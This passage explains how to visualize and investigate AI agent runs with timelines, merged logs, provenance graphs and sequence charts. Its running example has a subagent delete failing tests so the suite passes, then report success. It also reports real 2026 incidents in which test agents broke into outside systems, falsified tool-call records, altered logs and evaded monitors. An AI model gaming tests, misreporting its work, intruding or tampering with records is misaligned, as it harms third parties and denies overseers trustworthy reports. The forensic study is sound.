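With only two runs, a reviewer could also subtract the times by hand. Wang and colleagues found that alignment saved no time with five records on one screen but a lot with twenty, so it is more likely to help a developer who has run the same task twenty times. Alignment synchronizes the runs at only one event, and the events before and after it may still not line up. Matching two sequences event by event fixes this but gives up the common time scale.

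### Clock time, step number or compressed time

A timeline needs a rule for turning time into distance, whether or not it is aligned. *Timelines Revisited* (Brehmer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 263 timelines and timeline tools and found that 148 used calendar or clock time and 104 showed only the order of events, usually with equal spacing. Only 16 measured time from a shared event, as LifeLines2 does. Many of these timelines came from history books and news graphics, so the counts show what readers are used to, not what works best for analysis.

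Clock time is the right choice for questions about delay or about whether two agents were working at once. But agents often make several quick tool calls and then wait a long time for a model or a test suite, so the waiting takes up most of the chart. Spacing by step number gives each step the same width, however long it took. Run A has 11 model and tool calls, excluding the call that encloses the subagent's work, so each gets about 82 pixels on a 900-pixel chart. The deletion of the tests widens from 5 pixels to about 82. Step numbers don't work well for parallel agents, though, because steps that happen at the same time have no natural order.

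Park and Choi (2014), in *V-Model*, give some evidence on this choice from 80 medical students and hospital residents. Half saw patient histories in LifeLines, and half saw them in a display that orders events without regard to the time between them and links each medical problem to the resulting treatment. For questions about long histories, 95% of answers from the ordered display were correct, against 55% from LifeLines, and the median response time was 35 seconds instead of 93. LifeLines was faster for judging how events relate in time, at 7.6 seconds against 10. Park and Choi chose questions that would bring out the differences, and the links between problems and treatments may account for part of the advantage. The results are still consistent with using step order to read through a long run and clock time to answer questions about timing.

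*EventLines* (Wong and Elmqvist, 2025) proposes a method of compressing time that gives every interval between neighboring times in the record the same width. A record with *n* different times on a chart *W* pixels wide has *n* − 1 intervals of *W*/(*n* − 1) pixels each. This is a compromise because time runs evenly within an interval, but the scale changes from one interval to the next.

The starts and ends of run A's steps give 12 different times: 0, 10, 40, 50, 65, 66, 85, 86, 95, 125, 150 and 180. Each of the 11 intervals between them is 82 pixels wide, the same as when steps are placed by number, because nothing in run A happens in parallel. The one second in which the subagent deletes the tests is as wide as each 30-second test run, so a reader who forgets that the scale has changed will misjudge their relative durations by a factor of 30.

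Wong and Elmqvist therefore use the axis line to show how much time each interval contains. They drew six versions, in which a more compressed interval has a thicker line with square transitions, a thicker line with curved transitions, more and shorter dashes, a less transparent line, more coils, or taller coils. In an online experiment, people saw timelines with 100 events and chose which of three marked intervals covered the most time. Wong and Elmqvist analyzed results from 90 participants, 15 per version. The number of coils worked best and transparency did poorly, but the versions didn't separate into clear groups, and all worked about equally well when the differences in compression were obvious. The experiment didn't include an ordinary timeline, which they expected to easily outperform all six on this task. They suggest letting viewers switch between the ordinary and compressed scales.

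Compression also makes the chart depend on how much the software logs. Suppose the test program in run A logs a progress update every second during the second test run. That adds 29 new times, so the chart has 40 intervals of 22.5 pixels each. The test run now covers 30 of them, or three quarters of the chart, and the deletion shrinks to 22.5 pixels. A viewer for agent runs should probably compute the intervals only from model calls and tool calls.

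Compressing time can also break alignment. In both run A and run C, the edit comes 45 seconds after the failing result, but run A has four intervals between those events and run C has one. If the viewer compresses each run separately, the edits no longer line up.

### How an aligned view misleads

The choice of sentinel event determines what the reviewer can compare. If runs are aligned at the first failing test, the failure may come from a real bug in one run and, in another, from a missing software package that stops every test from starting, so the two situations differ. The reviewer also has to choose between the start and the end of the test run. If one agent's tests take 30 seconds and another's take five minutes, aligning at the start makes the second agent look slow to react when it was only waiting for the result. LifeLines2 accepts only point events, and a later Maryland program,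 EventFlow, added intervals.

An error status is a particularly poor sentinel. If developers follow Honeycomb's advice and copy a failed tool call's status to its parent span, the earliest span with an error in run A is the lead agent's span, which starts at second 0. Every run with such an early failure would then be aligned at its start instead of at the failure.

Dropped runs are harder to notice, because the chart looks complete without them. Suppose a reviewer aligns 100 runs at the first failing test and 60 of them have one. Some of the other 40 agents may have fixed the bug before testing, while others may never have run the tests, which a reviewer would want to know. If 15 of the visible runs go on to edit a test file, that is 25% of the runs on the screen but could be as low as 15% of the whole batch. Aligning at the second failing test would also drop run A, whose tests pass after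 the deletion, and any other run in which the agent cheats successfully after the first failure. The viewer should at least show how many runs it has dropped and let the reviewer open them.

Repeated events complicate both alignment and ranking. Wang and colleagues describe how an emergency physician, a cardiologist and a billing clerk may each record the same heart attack within three days, which is hard to distinguish from three heart attacks. Agent software can produce similar duplicates if both the tool and the program around it log the same failure. A reviewer who aligns runs at the second failing test then gets the first one again, and ranking by failures puts the runs with the most duplicated logging at the top. A viewer can merge entries that share a tool-call ID. Merging entries only because they are close in time is riskier, since an agent may retry a command several times in a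 few seconds and fail each time.

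## Merging logs from several machines into one timeline

After an incident, an investigator more often has several records of the same run, kept by different machines, than records of different runs to align. To put the events in order, the investigator merges the logs and file timestamps into a single chronological list called a super-timeline.

### When the agent's own trace is not enough

A trace can have gaps, and it mostly records what the agent asked for, what the tools returned and what the model wrote about it. Other systems record the effects of the agent's actions. A test server logs how many tests it ran, a file system stores when a file last changed, and any outside computer the agent reached may have its own logs. If the tracing software for run A dropped the tool results, the trace would still contain the subagent's "all tests pass", but only the test server's log would show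 that it ran 37 tests.

The model's own text can also mislead readers. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behavior in transcripts, on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 kept calling the real internet a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed Claude's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the figure rose to about 50%.

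In that case, the better evidence was still in the trace. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests that harm may be hard to establish from a transcript alone. The affected systems may have better evidence, but someone has to look for it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations by late July, and that neither had noticed anything.

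### How to build a super-timeline

Guðjónsson (2010), in *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline*, starts from ordinary criminal investigations, where it matters when things happened and in what order. His program log2timeline gathered this information from a computer automatically. It is now part of Plaso, a free set of tools that builds super-timelines by default. Analysts often load the result into Timesketch, a free web application for searching and annotating timelines. The procedure has seven steps:

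1. Collect the sources. For an agent run, these are the trace, the disk of the machine where the tools ran, the logs of any servers involved and perhaps those of network equipment. Agents often work in temporary environments, so someone has to copy the disk before the system deletes it.
2. Parse each source into a common record. Each record needs a time, a note of what that time means, the source and a description. Plaso's *Using log2timeline.py* describes one command that goes through a whole disk copy with a predefined set of parsers and writes everything to one storage file. Timesketch also accepts ordinary tables, so an investigator can add a trace by exporting the start and end of each span as rows.
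3. Convert all times to one time zone. Plaso exports in UTC unless the user chooses otherwise. A log in local time that doesn't name its zone can end up whole hours away from the events it belongs with.
4. Merge the records and sort them by time.
5. Remove duplicates, such as the same log entry found again in a backup. Two machines' records of the same event are not duplicates, and the investigator will need both to check the clocks.
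6. Filter by period, source or content. The original log2timeline mostly searched whole lines of text, and Plaso notes that it had no easy way to filter by one particular attribute.
7. Tag and annotate. In Timesketch, several analysts can label the same events, comment on them and save their searches.

### What file timestamps can prove

Many entries in a super-timeline come from file timestamps. Most file systems keep up to four per file and store only the latest value of each.

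| Timestamp | What updates it | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | Writing to the contents | When the last write happened | Programs can set it to any value, and unpacking an archive often restores an old one |
| Accessed | Reading the file | That some program opened the file | Many systems update it only occasionally, and a virus scanner counts as a reader |
| Changed | Writing to the contents, or altering details such as the permissions | That something touched the file, even if the modified time is old | A harmless change of permissions updates it too |
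| Created | The arrival of the file on this disk | When this copy appeared | The contents may be much older, and some editors replace the file each time they save |

In run A, the test file's modified time is second 85, and the source file's predates the run. In run B, it is the other way around. An investigator with a copy of the disk can therefore tell the two runs apart even if the tracing software stored no tool arguments.

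The modified time doesn't show what changed or which program changed it, and it is easy to lose. If a formatting tool rewrote the test file at second 130, it would overwrite the value 85, and downloading a fresh copy of the project gives every file a new modified time. If the subagent had deleted the test file, the disk might show only that something in the folder had changed. Even when the timestamp survives, the only evidence connecting the change to the subagent is that the times match, whereas a provenance graph records the connection directly.

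### Run A with a slow clock

Suppose run A's tests execute on a separate server whose clock is 12 seconds slow, and the subagent's part of the trace is missing. The investigator has the lead agent's trace, a copy of the disk from the agent's machine, and the server's log. The two right-hand columns give times in seconds from the start of the run, and the rows are sorted by logged time.

| Source | Event | Logged | Corrected |
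|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | First test run starts | −2 | 10 |
| Lead agent's trace | First model call starts | 0 | 0 |
| Lead agent's trace | First test run starts | 10 | 10 |
| Test server | First test run ends | 28 | 40 |
| Lead agent's trace | First test results arrive | 40 | 40 |
| Test server | Second test run starts | 83 | 95 |
| Disk | Test file modified | 85 | 85 |
| Test server | Second test run ends | 113 | 125 |
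| Lead agent's trace | Subagent returns | 150 | 150 |

The second test run starts two seconds before the test file changes, according to the logged times. An investigator could conclude that the tests passed in their original form, so the edit didn't affect the result. If the server logs only "passed", without the number of tests, neither entry looks wrong.

The first row shows the problem, because the server can't have started testing two seconds before the run began. The server and the lead agent's trace both recorded the first test run, so the investigator can use it to compare the clocks. The test ran from 10 to 40 seconds in the trace and from −2 to 28 in the server's log, a difference of 12 seconds at both ends. Adding 12 seconds to every time in the server's log moves the second test run to 95, nine seconds after the edit finished.

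Real messages take time to travel, so the correction is usually a range. Suppose the server's clock is *k* seconds slow. The server can't receive a request before the agent sends it, so *k* is at least the sending time on the agent's clock minus the arrival time on the server's clock. The agent can't receive the results before the server sends them, so *k* is at most the arrival time on the agent's clock minus the sending time on the server's clock. If each message takes 0.2 seconds, the server logs −1.8 and 27.8, and *k* lies between 11.8 and 12.2. This is precise enough for run A, since any value above 3 puts the second test run after the edit. For events closer together than the width of the range, the investigator has to infer the order from the messages between the machines instead of the clocks.

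A single comparison measures the error only at that moment. Clocks drift, and a server may correct its clock during a run. If this server had done so at second 60, it would have logged the second test run correctly at 95, and adding 12 would wrongly move it to 107. A second shared event late in the run can reveal such a change. For example, the server might send a report file at 113 by its own clock, and the disk of the agent's machine might show that the file arrived at 125, which is again 12 seconds later. The investigator should keep the original times next to the corrected ones so that others can check the correction.

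### Narrowing the list and summarizing it

A single computer's super-timeline can easily contain millions of entries, so much of the work is deciding what to leave out. Reviews of 2026 incidents show how these decisions can go wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' conduct for two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They estimated that this set contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger scale and put the share at about 30%. A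 search for known signs of an intrusion tends to miss activity that nobody knows about yet. OpenAI then added every transcript that mentioned the message board the agents had used to communicate, which raised the share to a little over 90%.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its July review, which covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August only because it was assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A much wider scan afterwards found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

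After filtering, someone has to turn the remaining entries into a short account of what happened. Simple rules can do part of this, such as combining the start of a test run, its report file and its end into one line that reads "test run, 37 passed". Investigators now leave much of the rest to language models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to rebuild the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days, but it gives no error rate. It had to use a model on its own machines because the safety filters of commercial models blocked requests that contained the attackers' commands.

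Wijk and colleagues are more critical of the method. Their AI agents used about $400,000 in computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made some mistakes that went unnoticed for a while, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The investigators also had a model sort messages into 56 kinds of work, but it was so unreliable at telling tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scoring program that they merged the two groups. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have covered so much material by hand in their six days on site.

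### What the records settled in the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face's log showed what the attackers had done on its systems, but not who was running them. When the company published its disclosure on July 16, it didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on its own systems on July 19. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matching names and credentials connected the two investigations without anyone needing to compare clocks.

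The exact order of events was harder to establish. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. They then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If message *m*₁ has the known time *t*₁ and message *m*₂ has the known time *t*₂, a message *m* between them gets this estimate:

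*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*m* − *m*₁)/(*m*₂ − *m*₁)

To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse.

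Even an ordinary timing error can reverse the order of two events in a merged timeline. Suppose the investigator knows only when run A started and ended. If they spread its 11 model and tool calls evenly over the 180 seconds, the edit appears to start at second 98 instead of 85. If the test server has a correct clock and logs the second test run at second 95, the edit again appears to come after the test. The order within the trace is still right, so the mistake arises only when the investigator merges the two records. Wijk and colleagues were similarly unsure which agents had first managed to falsify the record of a tool call, and they list inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation for the order they found.

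They also used a second record, a copy of the message board, to check whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages from it at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.

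More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but can't rule out subtler cases. Agents also altered log files they could access, but this didn't affect the transcripts because a separate mechanism recorded them. An investigator should therefore find out which records in a super-timeline the agent could change, and give more weight to the others.

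Anthropic relied mainly on transcripts for its September assessment. They recorded in detail what the models had tried to do but were less reliable about what had happened on outside systems. Anthropic later corrected two details. A harmful software package published by one model was public for less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and another model had gained access to one neighboring system rather than several. Logs from the package registry and the neighboring systems would be the most direct evidence on both points.

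## Tracing what a run changed with a provenance graph

A provenance graph links each result to the actions and inputs that produced it, so a reviewer can start from a result and work backward. Unlike a file timestamp, it also shows which action changed a file and which later results depended on the change.

### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard vocabulary for such graphs, from the consortium behind many of the web's technical standards. It has three types of node:

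- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a test result.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A test run is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organization or a program, so the word is broader here than "AI agent".

Named relations connect the nodes:

| Relation | Connects | Example from run A |
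|---|---|---|
| Used | Activity → entity | Second test run → new test file |
| Was generated by | Entity → activity | New test file → edit |
| Was derived from | Entity → entity | New test file → old test file |
| Was associated with | Activity → agent | Edit → subagent |
| Acted on behalf of | Agent → agent | Subagent → lead agent |

These arrows point from a result back to its source. Some drawings reverse them to follow the flow of information, so a reader should check the direction first.

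An entity has fixed aspects, so a thing that changes becomes a new entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston becomes a new entity once someone has driven it to Cambridge. Likewise, every edit to a file creates a new version with its own node. The old version stays in the graph even though it is no longer on disk.

Derivation is harder to establish than use or generation. W3C notes that one wouldn't normally call a painting a derivation of paint that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. Similarly, in Run A, the subagent read the source file and then edited the test file, but this doesn't prove that the source file influenced the edit.

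### Searching backward and forward in run A

A backward search traces what produced a result. It finds the activity that generated the result, then the entities that activity used, then the activities that generated those entities, and so on until it reaches entities that existed before the run. The sketch below starts from run A's final report. Each arrow points to the activity that generated an entity, and the lines indented beneath show what that activity used. The sketch omits the other text in the models' prompts.

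```
Final report to the user          <- lead's model call, 150-180
  Message "all tests pass"        <- subagent's model call, 125-150
    Result: 37 tests, all pass    <- test run, 95-125
      Source file, version 1         (older than the run)
      Test file, version 2        <- edit, 85-86
        Test file, version 1         (older than the run)
```

The good news in the report is based on a result of 37 tests. That result depends on a new version of the test file, which the subagent's edit generated. The source file appears only as version 1, so the run did not change it. A reviewer who expected a repair would expect to see version 2 of the source file and version 1 of the test file, as in run B's graph.

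The edit took one second, so it is tiny on a timeline, but in the graph it is as large as any other step and lies directly on the path from the report. The graph helps more in a long run. If an agent has made 300 edits, searching the trace for edits finds all 300, while searching backward from the reported result finds only those it depended on. The reviewer still has to judge those edits, because the graph would look the same if the user had asked the agent to remove three outdated tests.

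A forward search finds what an action affected. From the edit, it leads to the new test file, the second test result, the subagent's message and the final report. Those are the claims someone would have to correct. The first test result isn't among them, so its three failures are still valid.

In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) measured how much the distance between two steps in time order differs from their distance along recorded links. They studied agents that read text planted by an attacker and later took a sensitive action, such as sending an email. An agent might save the planted text in a note at step 6 and open the note at step 24, so the two steps are 18 apart in time order but connected by one link.

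Hossain and Haldar measured the distance between planted text and a later action in 454 pairs from 360 runs. The median distance was 23 steps in time order and 12 in the graph, and the graph had the shorter path in 96.9% of pairs. This percentage is less impressive than it sounds because the graph also contains the time-order links, so its path can never be longer and one shortcut anywhere makes it shorter. When they removed the links between tool calls and their results, the share was still 91.0%, but the median saving fell from 9 steps to 3. On a set of shorter banking tasks, only 33.8% of pairs had a shorter path. The size of the saving didn't reliably predict whether an attack succeeded, so a reviewer can use a short path to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that the text influenced the action.

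### Backtracking an intrusion

Security researchers developed these searches to investigate break-ins. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes BackTracker, which logs the requests programs make to the operating system. A program comes to depend on any file it reads and on the program that started it, and a file comes to depend on any program that writes to it.

An administrator begins with something suspicious, such as a modified system file, and BackTracker works through the log in reverse:

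1. It puts the suspicious object in the graph, with the time by which the object was already wrong.
2. It reads the log from the last event to the first.
3. If an event affected an object in the graph before that object's time limit, it adds the source of the effect. The event's time becomes the limit for the source.
4. It skips all other events.

The time limits serve the same purpose as file versions. If a formatting tool rewrites run A's test file at second 130, a backward search from the second test result skips the rewrite, because the test program had already read the file. The search keeps the edit at second 85, although the file's timestamp no longer shows it.

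King and Chen tried BackTracker on a machine they had left open to attackers. In one case, they noticed that someone had altered the login program. The log for that day contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. The backward search reduced this to 5,281 objects, and filters then cut it to 24 objects and 28 events. On a much busier workload, the logging slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day.

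The filters can hide files that matter. One ignores files that connect nearly everything, such as the command history that every session reads and writes, and King and Chen warn that this can remove a vital link. A safer filter hides files that programs read but never changed, since no attack path can run through them. In run A, however, that filter would hide the source file, even though half of the evidence is that nobody changed it.

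In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues added forward search and links between machines. They released a worm on four web servers. A backward search from a suspicious program on one server led to the server where the worm had entered, and a forward search from there found the other two infected servers. The searches followed only selected network messages, because following all of them makes the graph enormous.

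### Dependency explosion

Graphs grow so large because the log records a program's inputs and outputs, but not which input affected which output. The safe assumption is that every output depends on every earlier input. For a program that runs for hours, this assumption links almost everything to everything else, a problem known as dependency explosion.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu give the example of a user who reads 14 emails and visits 11 websites in 29 minutes. One email links to a malicious page, which installs a hidden program. A backward search from that program reaches the browser and then more than 200 network connections, any of which could be the source. The graph has 354 edges.

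Their remedy, BEEP, relies on the fact that long-running programs usually handle one request at a time in a loop. It treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and records when one unit hands work to another. This reduces the example to 23 links and identifies both the email and the page. Across three case studies, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average. But a smaller graph is not always better. An older method, which split programs at each network read, cut the same example to 145 links but lost the connection to the email.

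In *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar keep each program whole and label data from doubtful sources as suspicious. The label weakens over time and as the data passes through ordinary programs. In tests on simulated attacks, this made the graphs 35 times smaller and cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten, without losing any significant attacker activity. The method assumes that a harmful input takes over a healthy program soon after the program reads it.

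### Why language models make it worse

Anything in a model's prompt may have influenced its response. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that labels each message, for example as untrusted. Each response inherits the labels of everything in the prompt, including the tool descriptions. This never misses an influence, but the paper acknowledges that it may be too cautious.

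Each prompt repeats the earlier ones, so the number of possible links grows quickly. The lead agent in Pilditch and colleagues' research-paper run made 554 tool calls. If one model call followed each of them and the agent never compacted its conversation, the model calls would have 153,735 links to tool results.

BEEP's remedy doesn't carry over well because a pass through the agent loop, which seems the natural unit, takes in the whole conversation. Subagents make better boundaries, since the lead agent receives only their final messages. Lowering suspicion over time is also risky when an agent can save an instruction in a note and act on it much later. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions, but doesn't use, another approach: working out which messages influenced a response and then regenerating it from those messages alone.

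In run A, the useful part of the graph mostly avoids this problem, because the path from the second test result to the edit goes through a test program and a file, without any model call. The problem arises only when a reviewer next asks why the subagent decided to delete the tests, since anything in the prompt could have caused that decision.

### Recorded links and inferred links

A graph can mix links that software logged with links that someone guessed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for AI agents, sort links by origin:

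- Instrumented links come from the software that runs the agent, which logs, for example, that a tool call produced a result.
- Inferred links come from a person or a model that judges the record afterwards.
- Declared links come from the agent itself, such as a citation or a stated reason. The survey ranks these as the weakest.

The survey also has a category for links that a program computes from the rest of the graph. It doesn't treat time order as a link, because one step can follow another without depending on it. It advises against giving a single accuracy figure for a graph that mixes logged and inferred links, since many easy logged links could hide poor accuracy on the inferred ones. A viewer could distinguish the types by drawing logged links as solid lines and the rest as dashed lines.

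Missing and false links both cause problems. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a graph to repair an agent's stored notes after an error. A missing link leaves some contaminated notes in place, and a false one makes the system discard good notes.

#### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C provenance model to AI agents and logs provenance links while the agent works. It records each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, and it links each tool call to the model calls that informed it. Developers add a short marker to each tool's code and route model calls through a program that records them.

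The demonstration imitates a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics simulation scores several settings and an agent chooses one. A reviewer can query the graph to find the prompt and response behind a surprising choice at layer 2, or to trace faulty data back to a sensor. Souza and colleagues show five such queries but don't measure how complete the graph is or whether it helps people. Because each choice uses the previous one, a forward search from a mistake at layer 2 returns every later layer, possibly thousands, whether or not the mistake affected them.

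#### AgentTrails

Most existing traces have no such links. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, present a prototype that reconstructs them from an ordinary chronological log. It works in three stages:

1. It collects the file names, web addresses and identifiers in each tool's response. If a later call's arguments contain one of them, it adds a link.
2. It looks for weaker signs, such as shared values or search terms, and stores these matches as candidates.
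3. A language model suggests changes to the graph. The program rejects any that involve nonexistent nodes or run backward in time.

The graph keeps the three kinds of evidence distinct. In one example, an agent calculates a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log only lists the calls, while the graph shows that several physical constants go into one intermediate value, which is then used in two separate calculations behind the final answer. To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces. They call the early results promising but give no figures.

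In Run A, the first stage would probably miss the link between the new test file and the second test result, because it relies on shared names. The response to the edit names the test file, but the command for the second test run may just be "run all tests". The later stages might add the link, but only as a guess. PROV-AGENT would also miss it if it recorded only the test tool's arguments and output. An operating-system log like BackTracker's would contain the link, because the test program has to open the file.

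#### Graph of Trace

In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a research agent reports each finished subtask to a second model, which writes a node for it and chooses the node's parents. A program then checks that the parents exist and that the links don't form a loop. The user sees the graph grow beside the conversation and can click a node to read its description and open its output files.

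Five experts used it to reproduce published research in seven cases. They judged 101 of 103 nodes (98%) and 120 of 125 links (96%) correct. These figures may not account for links that the monitor left out, and Gao and colleagues report several omissions. Some graphs lacked links from preparatory steps to the experiments that needed them, or from some experiments to the final report. After long runs, the monitor sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, so independent experiments looked like a sequence.

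On a five-point scale, the experts rated the graph 4.43 for interpretability, 4.14 for appearance and 4.29 for usability. They rated the usability of raw conversations, logs and code 2.51. One of the seven scores behind that average is 0.8, below the scale's minimum of 1, but correcting it to 1 would hardly change the average. The largest graph, with 23 nodes, got only 2 for both interpretability and usability. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that graphs with hundreds of nodes would need ways to group and collapse the nodes. They didn't test whether the experts found more mistakes with the graph.

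The monitor depends on what the agent reports. Under the monitor's instructions, the agent should not report debugging, but should report a step when in doubt. In run A, the subagent could treat the deletion of three tests as debugging, and the graph would then have no node for that edit.

#### Inferring influence through a model

Graph of Trace links whole subtasks, while *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tries to establish whether a particular text influenced a particular action. The paper's program, NeuroTaint, first checks whether the action contains the text's content, even in different words. If it doesn't, NeuroTaint assesses whether the agent would have acted the same way with neutral content in place of the text. This second check can reveal influence that leaves no copied words, as when a planted search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside address.

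Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. Of the influences it reported, 92.1% were real, and it found 93.5% of all real ones. Its combined score was 0.928, against 0.522 for a system that relies on labels and known tool paths. The scenarios match the types of influence that NeuroTaint targets, so it may score lower on others. NeuroTaint also needs a list of suspicious sources and sensitive actions. The default list covers common agent tools, but run A's edit is a routine action for a coding agent. NeuroTaint would examine it only if the reviewer first marked changes to test files as sensitive.

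## Following messages between agents with lanes and sequence charts

A provenance graph starts from a result and follows files and data, but when several agents share a run, a reviewer may also need to know what each agent had been told when it acted. Lane diagrams and sequence charts show this by giving each participant its own line or row, which separates the messages between participants from the work each did alone.

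### Sequence charts

ETSI's *Message Sequence Charts (MSC)*, a page from the European telecommunications standards body, notes that industry has long used such charts to visualize selected message traces. The formal rules are in ITU-T's *Message Sequence Chart (MSC)* (1999), a standard from the United Nations telecommunication agency, also known as Z.120:

- Each participant has a vertical line, and time runs downward.
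- An arrow between two lines is a message. Sending it and receiving it are separate events.
- Events on the same line normally happened in the order drawn.
- Only messages and explicit ordering marks put events on different lines in order. If no chain of them connects two events, their relative height on the page means nothing.

A message sequence chart has no time scale, so a hundred seconds can take up as little space as one. An arrow that ends in a black dot represents a message that was sent but never received. The current edition of ITU-T's standard for these charts, from 2011, is a maintenance update.

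Software developers mostly know the closely related sequence diagram from UML, a standard set of diagrams for software design. Its vertical lines are called lifelines, and replies usually appear as dashed arrows. Thin bars on a lifeline show when a participant is active.

Here is run A as a sequence chart. An `o` marks a step with no message between participants. The chart omits the model calls and adds times at the left.

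```
Seconds  User             Lead agent            Subagent
0         |---- fix tests ---->|                    |
10-40     |                    o run tests: 3 fail  |
50        |                    |----- repair ------>|
65        |                    |                    o read source file
85        |                    |                    o edit test file
95-125    |                    |                    o run tests: 37 pass
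150       |                    |<- all tests pass --|
180       |<---- success ------|                    |
```

Only two messages pass between the agents, the request at second 50 and the report at second 150. The edit stays on the subagent's line, and the subagent didn't mention it in the report, so the lead agent could not have learned of it from a message. When the lead agent falsely reported success, it was passing on what it had received, not concealing a deletion it knew about. It was still careless, because it had seen 40 tests at the start and could have run them again.

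Run B's chart looks the same unless the software labels the subagent's own steps with details such as the file name or the number of tests.

### Lanes on a time axis

A swimlane chart gives each participant a horizontal row on a shared time axis. (In business diagrams, "swimlane" also describes flowcharts divided by department, often without a time axis.) In this sketch of run A, each character stands for five seconds. `M` is a model call, `T` a test run, `R` a file read and `E` an edit. The one-second steps appear wider than they should.

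```
Seconds      0         50        100       150   180
Lead agent   MMTTTTTTMM                    MMMMMM
Subagent               MMMRMMMEMTTTTTTMMMMM
```

Unlike the timeline with one row per category, this chart shows the handover at second 50. It also shows the lead agent's 100-second wait to scale, which the sequence chart doesn't.

However, the lanes don't show messages, so a reader has to infer the request and the report from where one lane stops and the other starts. That works for two agents that take turns. If five agents are active at once, the reader can see which ones were working but not which ones were messaging each other.

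### Happened-before and vector clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined the order that messages imply. Event *a* happened before event *b* in any of these cases:

1. Both belong to the same participant, and *a* came earlier.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
3. *a* happened before some event that happened before *b*.

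Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. This definition uses no clock readings, so it still works when the machines' clocks disagree.

Software can record this order with counters. In Lamport's scheme, each participant keeps one counter, increases it at every event and attaches its value to every message it sends. A participant that receives a message raises its counter above the attached value. A later event in the happened-before order then always has a higher number, but a higher number doesn't prove that an event came later in that order.

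A vector clock fixes this by giving each participant a list of counters, one for every participant. At each event, a participant adds one to its own entry. Every message carries the sender's list, and the receiver compares it with its own and keeps the larger value for each entry.

The example below uses the variant of run A in which the lead agent also starts a subagent to update the documentation. It shows only three messages (two requests and the repair subagent's report) and one edit by each subagent. The vector entries stand for the lead agent, the repair subagent and the documentation subagent.

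| Event | Single counter | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sends repair request | 1 | [1, 0, 0] |
| Lead sends documentation request | 2 | [2, 0, 0] |
| Repair subagent receives request | 2 | [1, 1, 0] |
| Repair subagent deletes tests | 3 | [1, 2, 0] |
| Documentation subagent receives request | 3 | [2, 0, 1] |
| Documentation subagent edits manual | 4 | [2, 0, 2] |
| Repair subagent sends report | 4 | [1, 3, 0] |
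| Lead receives report | 5 | [3, 3, 0] |

One event happened before another if none of its entries is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. The deletion, [1, 2, 0], therefore happened before the lead agent received the report, [3, 3, 0]. The deletion and the edit to the manual, [2, 0, 2], are concurrent because the deletion has the smaller first entry but the larger second one, although a reader could infer an order from their single counters of 3 and 4.

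Accurate clocks might show that one of these edits came two seconds before the other, but that order would be an accident of timing. If the model had responded a little more slowly to one subagent, the edits would have swapped places and nothing else in the run would have changed. Lamport later compared this to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other.

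The happened-before relation also means only that one event could have influenced another. The deletion happened before the lead agent received the report, so the report could have mentioned it. A reviewer can find out whether it did by reading the report.

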